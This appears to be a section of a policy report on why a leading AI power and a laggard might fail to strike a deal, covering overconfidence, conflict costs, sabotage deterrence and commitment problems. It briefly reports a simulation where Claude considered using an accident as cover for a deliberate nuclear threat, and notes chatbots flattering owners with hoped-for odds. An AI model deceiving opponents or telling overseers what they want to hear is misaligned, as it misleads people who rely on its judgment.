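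The government could correct for this by lowering its estimate for whichever plan looks best, and lowering it further when there are many plans or the estimates are very rough. Even specialists often fail to do this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two used a method that tends to exaggerate the benefits of the chosen policy for this reason. A war cabinet working in a hurry would probably fail to make the correction too.

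If several laboratories or governments could stake everything on a decisive lead, those that do will tend to be the ones that most overestimate their chances.

### Evidence from experiments and surveys

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether confident people start more wars. About 200 volunteers predicted how they would rank among all the players, then played against one another anonymously. They could negotiate over diamonds, invest in their armed forces or attack. Battles depended on military investment and some luck, and each winner received $10. Players who expected to rank higher were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks, and they tended to finish lower.

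This is fairly direct evidence that confidence and attack are linked, but it does not show that the confidence caused the attacks. The experimenters measured confidence rather than assigning it at random, so a taste for competition could explain both. Men were more overconfident and more likely to attack, which makes the cause harder to isolate. People may also start wars more readily in a game with a $10 prize than with real armies.

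The best evidence on real officials comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials studying at four military education institutions. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each survey asked them to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and others were forecasts. Altogether, the officials made 63,130 judgments.

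The officials were far too confident. The table shows how often statements turned out to be true at each numerical probability the officials assigned. For the higher probabilities, it also shows results from the Good Judgment Project, in which members of the public forecast world events.

| Stated chance of being true | True, security officials | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | – |
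| 80% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 57% | – |
| 95% | 62% | 85% |

Friedman scored the judgments by their squared error, so lower scores were better. Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials scored worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely did tend to be true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out most of what they knew. If they had been less certain about every judgment, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

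The national security officials Friedman studied were also especially prone to believing false statements. He suggests this could help explain mutual optimism, since each side can too easily believe "we will win." Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that he found similar biases among students and financial professionals, so company leaders may be no better calibrated than governments.

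If a frontrunner's estimate of 95 percent were as unreliable as these officials' estimates, its true chance of winning would be 62 percent. With a conflict cost of 0.05, the smallest share it should accept would fall from 0.90 to 0.57. The survey does not justify such a large correction, because the officials were giving quick answers to questions about the world, and none of them was estimating their own side's chance in a contest they had spent months planning.

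Studies of more careful judgments give mixed results. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. A study of American intelligence judgments on nuclear proliferation found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved later. Institutions can apparently correct some errors in people's first impressions, if leaders listen to those institutions. Friedman cites the George W. Bush administration as one whose leaders did not listen. Its senior members made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

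Leaders may become more confident just by making up their minds. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) attributes this to a change in how people think once they have made a decision. They look for ways to carry it out, become less open to contrary evidence and overrate their control over events. They may also see fewer ways to bargain. A frontrunner that had committed to winning the AI race might therefore dismiss an offer it would have considered carefully before it made that commitment.

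### Errors an AI leader might make

A secret AI project would have few outside critics to question its belief that it was about to win, and it would know little about its rivals' secret work. Fearon's theory predicts disagreement under these conditions, and American officials misjudged Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. The theory does not predict the size or direction of the error. For example, a frontrunner that imagined a hidden Chinese breakthrough might underrate its lead.

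Loyal advisers could also keep bad news from the person in charge. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders of personalist regimes, where power belongs to one individual, can act more freely on their biases because institutions and public opinion constrain them less. The biases she discusses include overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long plans will take. She writes about new nuclear powers, but the same could be true of a chief executive who controls a company's board, or a small faction within a government. Friedman's survey cannot show whether it is true of China, because China does not send officials to the institutions where he worked.

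Benchmark scores could also mislead a leader. An official who saw only CAISI's hacking results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would get a much stronger impression of American superiority than one who saw only the science results. Leaders could easily mistake test scores for a measure of military or political power, but this is not evidence that any particular leader has done so.

A frontrunner might also ask its own AI systems whether it would win. Chatbots often agree with their users too readily, partly because developers train them on answers that people liked. A system that had learned to please its owners might give them the odds they hoped for. This worry is reasonable, but flattery from ordinary chatbots is only indirect evidence of how a system built to give military advice would behave.

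In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. In 86 percent of matches, the simulation made at least one move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and opponents could mistake these accidents for deliberate moves. In one match, Anthropic's Claude reasoned that its opponent did not know about an accident, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. AI systems can evidently exploit private information as Fearon expects governments to. If governments relied on such systems in a crisis, they might find it no easier to agree on who would win. But being willing to mislead an opponent is different from overestimating one's own side's chances of winning.

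### When confidence is justified

Overconfidence is common, but a frontrunner that expects to win may still be right. In the example at the start of this section, the true chance could be 0.95, in which case the laggard would be the one refusing a deal it should accept. The officials in Friedman's study were also better at telling likely statements from unlikely ones than their scores suggest, so a government's high confidence is still some evidence of a real lead.

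A frontrunner that admits it may be overconfident can still have good reason to refuse to share power. Suppose the laggard will let it keep a 0.75 share, and the frontrunner does not know whether its chance of winning is 0.95 or 0.70. A contest is worth 0.90 to it in the first case and 0.65 in the second. If each additional bit of share is worth the same to the frontrunner, it should refuse if it thinks the higher figure is more than 40 percent likely to be right. It would need to be surer than this if each additional bit were worth less than the last.

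Overconfidence might even improve the frontrunner's position. Johnson and Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* discusses the idea that overconfidence can make success more likely by increasing ambition, persistence and the credibility of bluffs, though it notes that overconfidence also leads to hazardous decisions. A laboratory that is certain of winning may find it easier to attract investors and engineers. The frontrunner's confidence could also persuade the laggard to concede more. If the laggard raised its estimate of the frontrunner's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.85, it would concede up to 0.90, which is what the frontrunner demands.

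Better forecasting could make a deal easier to reach, but only if it brings the two estimates closer together. In Friedman's study, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before taking the survey. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the control group's 0.291 (lower is better). Their answers were also less extreme, averaging 23 points from 50 percent, compared with 28. If the same training moved both estimates in the example five points towards 50 percent, the frontrunner's would fall to 90 percent and the laggard's to 65 percent, and they would still be 25 points apart.

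AI forecasters could help more if both sides used the same system and gave it the same information. But each side wants to keep the most important information secret from the other. In principle, an AI system that both sides trusted could examine their secrets, report only the frontrunner's chance of winning and then erase everything else. Building one that a laggard would trust might be hard, because the frontrunner would probably have the best AI, and the laggard could suspect the frontrunner of tampering with it.

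Even a trusted forecast might disappoint the laggard. If both sides accepted an estimate of 0.70 for the frontrunner's chance of winning, the laggard could expect between 0.25 and 0.35 of the total. At 0.95, a deal would still be possible, but the laggard would get at most 0.10 and perhaps nothing.

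## Why the costs of conflict may count for little

Most of the examples so far have given each side a conflict cost of 0.05, a twentieth of everything at stake. A war between the United States and China could easily do more damage. But a frontrunner might expect to lose much less. It might hope to win without a destructive fight, or think the prize so large that the damage hardly matters. Its leaders might personally escape most of the damage, and its planners might underestimate it.

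### Winning cheaply

One way to win with little damage is to disarm the rival before it can retaliate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AI race, a nuclear first strike is worth attempting if V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where V is the value of winning, π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attempt.

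Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 10 percent chance of disarming the rival, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify the strike. With a 90 percent chance, it only needs to be worth about 12. An AI system that could find every submarine and missile launcher would therefore make a strike tempting for much smaller prizes. The paper assumes that a leader that controls AGI would face no credible retaliation, which is the point most in dispute.

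A frontrunner might also win without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI could become so rich that the others no longer mattered. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the biggest economy pulls away from the rest.

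Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, and the larger group's share has risen to 86 percent. By the time the larger group has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. No real economy could grow this way for long, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

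Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If every country had the same technology, those outside the United States, which produce three quarters of world output, could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. The United States and its allies together already have that share, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach it alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

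A leader that won this way would mainly lose trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade cutting everyone's output to a third. That would normally be a disaster, but if output were doubling every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover. It might accept a short period of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get terms that let it keep growing faster than everyone else.

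Davidson's main doubt is that laggards can grow quickly by copying technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so factories in Germany might end up building the new robots. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort that would make the United States poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks that either a small group that had seized power or a bloc of allies trying to leave authoritarian countries behind might make that effort.

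Davidson thinks it unlikely but possible that a single company could do the same. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with $1 trillion of it would have $512 trillion after nine months if its machines could copy themselves every month. Davidson estimates that just after AGI they would do so closer to once a year, although he later came to think faster copying more plausible. The company would also have to keep its own government from stepping in. He deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries, so his essay shows how a frontrunner could win with few losses if nobody tried to stop it.

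### A fixed loss and a growing prize

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the winner of the AI contest could eventually use much of the rest, the prize would be vastly larger than today's world economy, but the cities and factories that a war could destroy would be worth no more than they are now. A loss worth 5 percent of the present total would be a conflict cost of 0.05, which would fall to 0.00005 if the total grew a thousandfold.

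With p = 0.9, the smallest share the frontrunner would accept then rises from 0.85 to 0.89995. The same growth also shrinks the laggard's cost, so it would concede at most 0.90005. A deal is still possible in principle, but the two sides would gain almost nothing from it.

This argument holds only if the frontrunner values extra resources roughly in proportion to their amount. If its returns diminish steeply, with a = 0.1 in the earlier formula, a thousand times more resources are worth only about twice as much, and the cost falls only from 0.05 to 0.025.

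Some losses also grow with the prize. A war that wrecked the factories making advanced chips could delay or prevent the growth that made the prize so large. If the war carried a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the conflict cost would be at least 0.05, however rich the winner might have become. A leader who expected to die in a nuclear exchange would also care little about how much the survivors could gain.

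### Leaders who don't bear the costs

The people who decide whether to fight may not be the ones who suffer. In the report's basic formula, a leader who gets the full value of winning but bears only a tenth of the conflict cost counts that cost as 0.005 instead of 0.05, and so would demand at least 0.895 instead of 0.85.

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this problem more fully. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's. A leader's political bias, B, is the share of the gains the leader would receive divided by the share of the country's wealth the leader has at risk. A ruler who would get 10 percent of the spoils but owns only 1 percent of the country's wealth has a bias of 10. This ruler's share of the costs, including the losses from defeat, is a tenth of the ruler's share of the gains.

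If two countries are equally rich and cannot pay each other to keep the peace, a leader wants war when B × p × G is greater than C + (1 − p) × G. Here B is the leader's bias (the weight given to gains relative to losses), p is the chance of winning, G is the amount the winner takes from the loser, and C is what war costs each side. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, war costs each side 10 percent of its wealth and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. An unbiased leader would want war only if the chance of winning were above 62.5 percent, while a leader with a bias of 10 would want it at any chance above about 11 percent.

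Payments can prevent some of these wars. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that both prefer to war, as long as the recipient can be trusted not to attack afterwards. They suggest this could help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

A biased leader is harder to pay off because the leader barely cares what the country would lose in defeat. The rival has some chance of winning, so it will not pay as much as it would if defeat were certain. If the rival's leader is unbiased and the countries are equally rich, a payment can prevent the war only if C/G is at least (1 − p)(B − 1)/(B + 1), which is about 0.08 when p = 0.9 and B = 10. C/G is 0.25 in the example above, so even this very biased leader would accept a payment that the rival was willing to make. If the prize were so large that C/G was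 only 0.00005, the rival would not pay enough to prevent the war.

In this model, concessions could always persuade a frontrunner that was certain of winning not to fight, whatever its leader's bias, because the leader would have no risk of defeat to ignore. Bias therefore does the most harm when the frontrunner has a real chance of losing and the damage from war looks small compared with the spoils.

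Advanced AI could make leaders more biased. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the few people controlling a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as foreign rivals. They could keep most of the gains while the public suffered most of the damage from a war or a cyberattack. By contrast, an elected president who expected to lose office after a failed war might have a bias below 1 and be more cautious than the voters.

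Voters sometimes prefer a biased leader. In the same example with even odds, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 can get a rival with an unbiased leader to hand over 10 percent of its wealth to avoid war. If both countries choose leaders this biased, they fight. A frontrunner's public might therefore support a leader who seems too willing to risk conflict, in the hope of better terms.

### Costs that planners miss

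Planners can also underestimate the damage, and they may most easily misjudge the plans that seem to offer victory with the least damage. A disarming strike on a nuclear power, for example, would need thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it properly. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, it works about 90 percent of the time when each step is 99.99 percent reliable, but only about 37 percent of the time when each is 99.9 percent reliable.

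A planner might not be able to tell these levels of reliability apart without a real test. If failure meant retaliation that destroyed half of everything at stake, the conflict cost would be about 0.05 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. With p = 0.9, the frontrunner should demand about 0.85 if the steps are as reliable as it hopes, but only about 0.58 if they are slightly less reliable.

Cyber conflict is also difficult to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

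### How little room is left for a deal

Low costs also make it easier for misjudgment to prevent a deal. The table shows this effect when p is 0.9, and its last column gives the largest gap between the two sides' estimates that still allows a deal.

| Situation | Possible shares for the frontrunner | Disagreement that a deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's cost is 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 10 points |
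| The frontrunner's leader bears a tenth of its cost | 0.895 to 0.95 | 5.5 points |
| Both leaders bear a tenth of their costs | 0.895 to 0.905 | 1 point |
| The prize is a thousand times larger | 0.89995 to 0.90005 | 0.01 point |

Two governments are unlikely to agree on the odds of an unprecedented conflict to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If the prize is that large and both sides value it linearly, ordinary disagreement about those odds would be enough to prevent a deal.

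The middle rows are more hopeful. If only the frontrunner's leader is shielded from the damage, the laggard still wants to avoid a conflict and will give up a little more than its chances of losing would justify, and the range shrinks by less than half. This is probably the more common situation, since a laggard that expects to lose everything has good reason to fear a fight.

### Sabotage before the lead is complete

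The reasoning above depends on the frontrunner being able to estimate the costs of conflict in advance, but the laggard can raise those costs. The laggard has the strongest reason to do so before the lead becomes decisive, because resistance may be useless afterwards.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country seemed close to an AI monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Knowing that its rivals could do this, each country would hold back from seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that something like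 this is already happening, and that countries could make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see inside them and stating in advance how they would respond.

Countries have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and American cyber operations against North Korea. The last is weak evidence that sabotage works, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

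MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat would work. Countries would have to know when a rival had crossed a line. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as one such line, but ordinary programming assistants already speed up research, and they could improve gradually, with no obvious moment to attack. A rival might let inspectors in only under threat of attack, but the threat would be credible only if inspectors could already see what was happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

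Sabotage might also only slow a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the attack. Computer chips are spread across many sites, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

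A country that expects to dominate the world might accept a delay to its AI project. A rival would then have to threaten something worse to deter it, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that would make a wider war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make the situation more dangerous, because missile strikes would be the only threat left if AI projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage.

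These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would stop a determined frontrunner, but they don't show that the frontrunner would lose little in a contest. Delay alone could matter a great deal, because the American lead over China is only a few months, judging by public models. An attack that set the frontrunner back by the length of its lead would lower p as well as raise the frontrunner's costs of conflict. If threatening delay doesn't deter the frontrunner, the laggard may threaten something more dangerous.

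Defenders of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that building superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted their plan. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to make attacks less tempting by having the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks. This could prevent a war, but it would also lower the frontrunner's costs of conflict, making it less willing to share power.

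### How belief in a decisive lead could cause a war

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China and Russia understand it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack before it is finished. They might think that cyberattacks or conventional missiles could destroy enough data centres or chip factories without a full nuclear war, because the United States would not risk its own cities by responding with nuclear weapons.

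Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have less reason to race. The United States could hide its progress, but a project on this scale would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals could think they had a good enough chance of winning, which would require a very close race. Stealing American research may let rivals keep up, so preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

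A frontrunner may believe both that it will probably win and that winning will cost little, but a growing lead can also alarm its rivals and make them more likely to attack. Suppose that its chance of winning rises from 90 to 95 percent, while the chance of an attack rises from 5 to 30 percent. If an attack would destroy half of what is at stake, the frontrunner's expected cost rises from 2.5 to 15 percent of the stakes. The smallest share it should accept, which is its chance of winning minus this expected cost, falls from 87.5 to 80 percent even though it is more likely to win.

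Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. But a confident frontrunner would reject these numbers. If it valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever the rival did. It would prefer mutual restraint only if the dangers described in the paper were large and it believed in them.

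Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or be unable to destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The first reason seems weaker now that President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues also think a country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could give it an opportunity to attack.

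China might also prefer to let the United States go first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could plan to copy American advances and put them to better use. Attacking the laboratories they were learning from would then make little sense. Mueller thinks the risk of attack depends mainly on what leaders believe about AI, which may bear little relation to its actual capabilities. A frontrunner that boasted it would soon have a decisive lead could provoke an attack even if it never gained that lead.

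### Whether nuclear weapons would keep the costs high

A conflict would still do the frontrunner great harm if the laggard could destroy its cities. In the same collection, Fearon argues that even a superintelligence probably could not prevent this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. The attacker could never test its whole plan, so it would have little basis for estimating its chance of success.

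A perfect defence against missiles would not stop every nuclear attack, because a country could smuggle small bombs into the frontrunner's cities or hide them on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its small nuclear arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of disaster. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker, and a laggard facing permanent subordination might care a great deal.

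Fearon admits that his argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of enemy leaders, though he finds this far-fetched. A less exotic worry is that the defender may need years to build new submarines or rewire its command systems, so a sudden improvement in the frontrunner's AI could leave it exposed for a while. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even then. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

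AI advisers might not make governments more cautious in such a crisis. In the nuclear crises that *AI Arms and Influence* simulated with language models, opponents backed down after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. Threats worked mainly when the side making them had already shown that it would carry them out. The models had no real cities at risk, so these results are weak evidence of how a president would react, but a laggard could not safely assume that a frontrunner relying on AI advisers would take its threats seriously.

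Nuclear weapons can make it disastrous to invade China or overthrow its government, but they are much less useful for stopping the United States from building more data centres, refusing to sell robots or claiming most of the solar system's energy. To stop these, China would have to threaten nuclear war over actions that kill nobody. Such a threat might be believable if China's leaders thought that waiting would leave them powerless. Otherwise, a frontrunner could end up with nearly everything outside its rival's borders while leaving the rival safe within them.

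## Promises that stop binding once one side has won

Suppose the frontrunner and the laggard agree that the frontrunner would win a contest with probability p = 0.9, and that each would lose 0.05 by fighting. Both might then prefer a split in which the frontrunner keeps 0.90 and the laggard gets 0.10. But the laggard has to stop resisting now, and most of its 0.10 will arrive after the frontrunner has won and is able to keep everything.

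This commitment problem affects both sides. The laggard doubts that the frontrunner will keep its promise to share. The frontrunner could remove that doubt by handing over something it cannot take back, such as chips, technology or a veto, but the laggard might then use that concession to catch up and demand more.

### Why the laggard doubts the offer

A contest is worth 0.05 to the laggard. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, a promise of 0.10 is worth more than a contest only if the frontrunner is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. The frontrunner could raise its offer to 0.15, the most it would give up to avoid a contest, and the laggard should then accept if it thinks the frontrunner is more than a third likely to keep its promise. Offers above 0.15 don't help. A frontrunner that meant to break its promise could offer half the world without giving anything up, so a very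 generous promise might make the laggard more suspicious.

Some laggards may have to trust the frontrunner anyway. In a post on LessWrong, eva b describes the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that cannot compete allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. If a country would get nothing from a contest, even a promise with a 10 percent chance of being kept is worth having. But such a country has little to offer in return, so the frontrunner has little reason to make the promise or keep it.

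The same difficulty undermines drawing lots for a prize that the two sides cannot divide. A frontrunner that lost the draw would get nothing by honouring the result, but could still start a contest worth 0.85 to it. Powell (2006) therefore argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. Both sides would prefer some agreement to fighting, but they cannot trust each other to abide by it.

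### Why the frontrunner fears the gift

Powell, a political scientist, shows that bargaining can fail even when neither side is mistaken about anything. In his model, two countries divide something valuable every year, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can fight at any time to lock in its expected share, but fighting destroys part of the total. The balance of power also changes over time. Bargaining breaks down if the balance shifts in a single step by more than the amount fighting would destroy.

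Suppose that sharing power would cut the frontrunner's p from 0.90 to 0.60, because the laggard would receive chips and model weights that it could use to build its own systems. A contest after sharing would be worth 0.35 to the laggard, so it would concede at most 0.65. The laggard might sincerely promise to be content with 0.10, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it could get 0.35 by fighting. The frontrunner therefore refuses to share, because it expects 0.85 if it contests the outcome now and at most 0.65 if it shares first.

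In this example, sharing cuts p by 0.30, while avoiding a contest saves only 0.10. If sharing cut p only to 0.82, the laggard would still concede up to 0.87 afterwards, and a deal would be possible.

A delay can also help, because if the laggard needed many years to use the gift, the frontrunner could enjoy nearly everything in the meantime. In the example, the frontrunner would accept the later drop to 0.65 if at least 57 percent of the prize's total value came before the shift. That might be true of an ordinary industry, but probably not of advanced AI, where most of the expected value lies in the distant future.

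A frontrunner might try to share power a little at a time. Powell describes a surprising result from Fearon's model of countries bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If small concessions cause only small changes in power, the country losing ground never fights, even though each concession invites further demands. At every step, it gets enough from the current arrangement that fighting is no better than giving up a little more.

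The result can fail if a small concession shifts power a lot. Powell's example is a mountain pass, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage. The Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis had this kind of importance. In Powell's version of the model, if fighting would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, a concession makes war certain only if it shifts the odds by at least about 11 points. A frontrunner could hand over computer chips in monthly batches and stop if the laggard misbehaved. The weights of its best model are more like the mountain pass, because the laggard would get them all at once.

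If attacking first brings a large advantage, just continuing to negotiate can also shift the balance, because it gives the frontrunner's rival the chance to attack first. With the same losses from fighting, Powell's formula implies that no settlement is safe if a side's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Cyberattacks might well bring an advantage this large, because a routine update can at any time fix the weakness that a side was planning to exploit.

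A frontrunner may also dislike the expense of guarding against a rival it has not defeated. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or turn the United States into a dictatorship. Suppose the frontrunner and the laggard would each have to spend 0.06 of the total on guarding against betrayal. Only 0.88 would be left to divide, but a contest is worth 0.85 to one and 0.05 to the other, or 0.90 in total. At least one of them would then prefer a contest, even if the balance of power never changed. Cheap and reliable inspection could therefore make a deal possible just by reducing what the two sides spend on guarding against betrayal.

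### Sharing power inside a country

Dictators face a similar choice when they deal with generals, opposition parties and ethnic groups. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a ruler shares power only by both dividing the spoils and making them hard to take back. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs do not help them resist if the government changes its mind. Meng and colleagues call this a pure spoils transfer, which corresponds to benefit sharing in the AI case.

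Institutions can make a ruler worse off for breaking promises. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament gave the Crown budgets that lasted only one year, so the king had to keep coming back for money. A similar arrangement for AI might require the frontrunner's data centres to have a licence that expires unless other countries renew it.

A ruler can ignore a weak institution, and a ruler who wants to strengthen it can only offer promises. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. They give the example of Sudan, where, after a change of regime in 2019, the army promised elections within 39 months and the country's institutions could not hold it to its word. An international AI authority set up in a hurry might have the same problem. Strong institutions can also worry a ruler, because a small concession may help its recipients win larger ones later.

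Where institutions are weak, the other side needs some force of its own. Rebels who disarm after a civil war can no longer enforce the peace terms, so some settlements let them keep their weapons or join the national army. In Iraq, the Kurds' Peshmerga militia made it risky for the government to break its agreements on regional autonomy. But the Peshmerga also helped the Kurds break away in practice when the government was weak, after the wars of 1991 and 2003. Whatever enables a group to defend its share of power may also enable it to seize the rest, which Meng and colleagues call the threat-enhancing effect.

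A frontrunner could sign over a fifth of its computing power to a rival. If the rival kept the machines on its own soil, it could trust that nobody would switch them off, but it could also use them to train a competing model. If the machines stayed in the frontrunner's data centres, the rival would be no threat, but the frontrunner could take the computing power back whenever it liked.

Meng and colleagues argue that a ruler shares power only if the challenger can punish a refusal and will not do harm after getting its share, and if the ruler can accept the loss of wealth and freedom. A decisive lead removes the challenger's ability to punish. Paine, one of the colleagues, also finds in a model that a ruler has no need to share with a weak challenger, and that sharing can hasten the ruler's overthrow if it makes a weak challenger moderately strong. Challengers who are already moderately strong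 have the best chance of getting a share, though the ruler may still refuse because of what the ruler would lose.

Domestic rivalries can also prevent a deal between countries. In Powell's model, a ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it defeats a foreign rival than if it settles. Suppose the faction takes 80 percent of its country's resources while in office and 20 percent out of office, and has a 60 percent chance of staying in office after a settlement and an 80 percent chance after a victory. If the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning and fighting destroys a tenth of the total, the faction will demand at least 98 percent of the total, while the laggard will concede at most 91 percent. The frontrunner's country as a whole would gain from accepting 91 percent, but its leaders would lose, and the domestic opposition cannot credibly promise to compensate them.

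### Sharing technology to prevent a race

Sharing can work better if it leaves the gap between the two sides unchanged. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons.

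In the model, two countries repeatedly choose whether to do AI research. Research produces discoveries at random, each useful in itself. One discovery will eventually turn out to be a breakthrough that transforms the contest, but nobody knows which. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both countries. The leading country can share as much of its knowledge as it likes.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The leader can then expect to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to racing.

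Cash would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard a yearly sum to stay out of the race, the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to come back, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. Knowing this, the laggard would refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. The pact can survive imperfect monitoring, though large-scale cheating would presumably still be a problem.

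When technological leadership is very valuable, a race can be avoided only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate. A leader that is far ahead would rather race because the laggard probably can't catch up, and a laggard that is close behind would rather race because it might win. When the gap is moderate, the leader is worried enough to share and the laggard is discouraged enough to accept. This resembles Paine's result about rulers and challengers, although the two models work differently.

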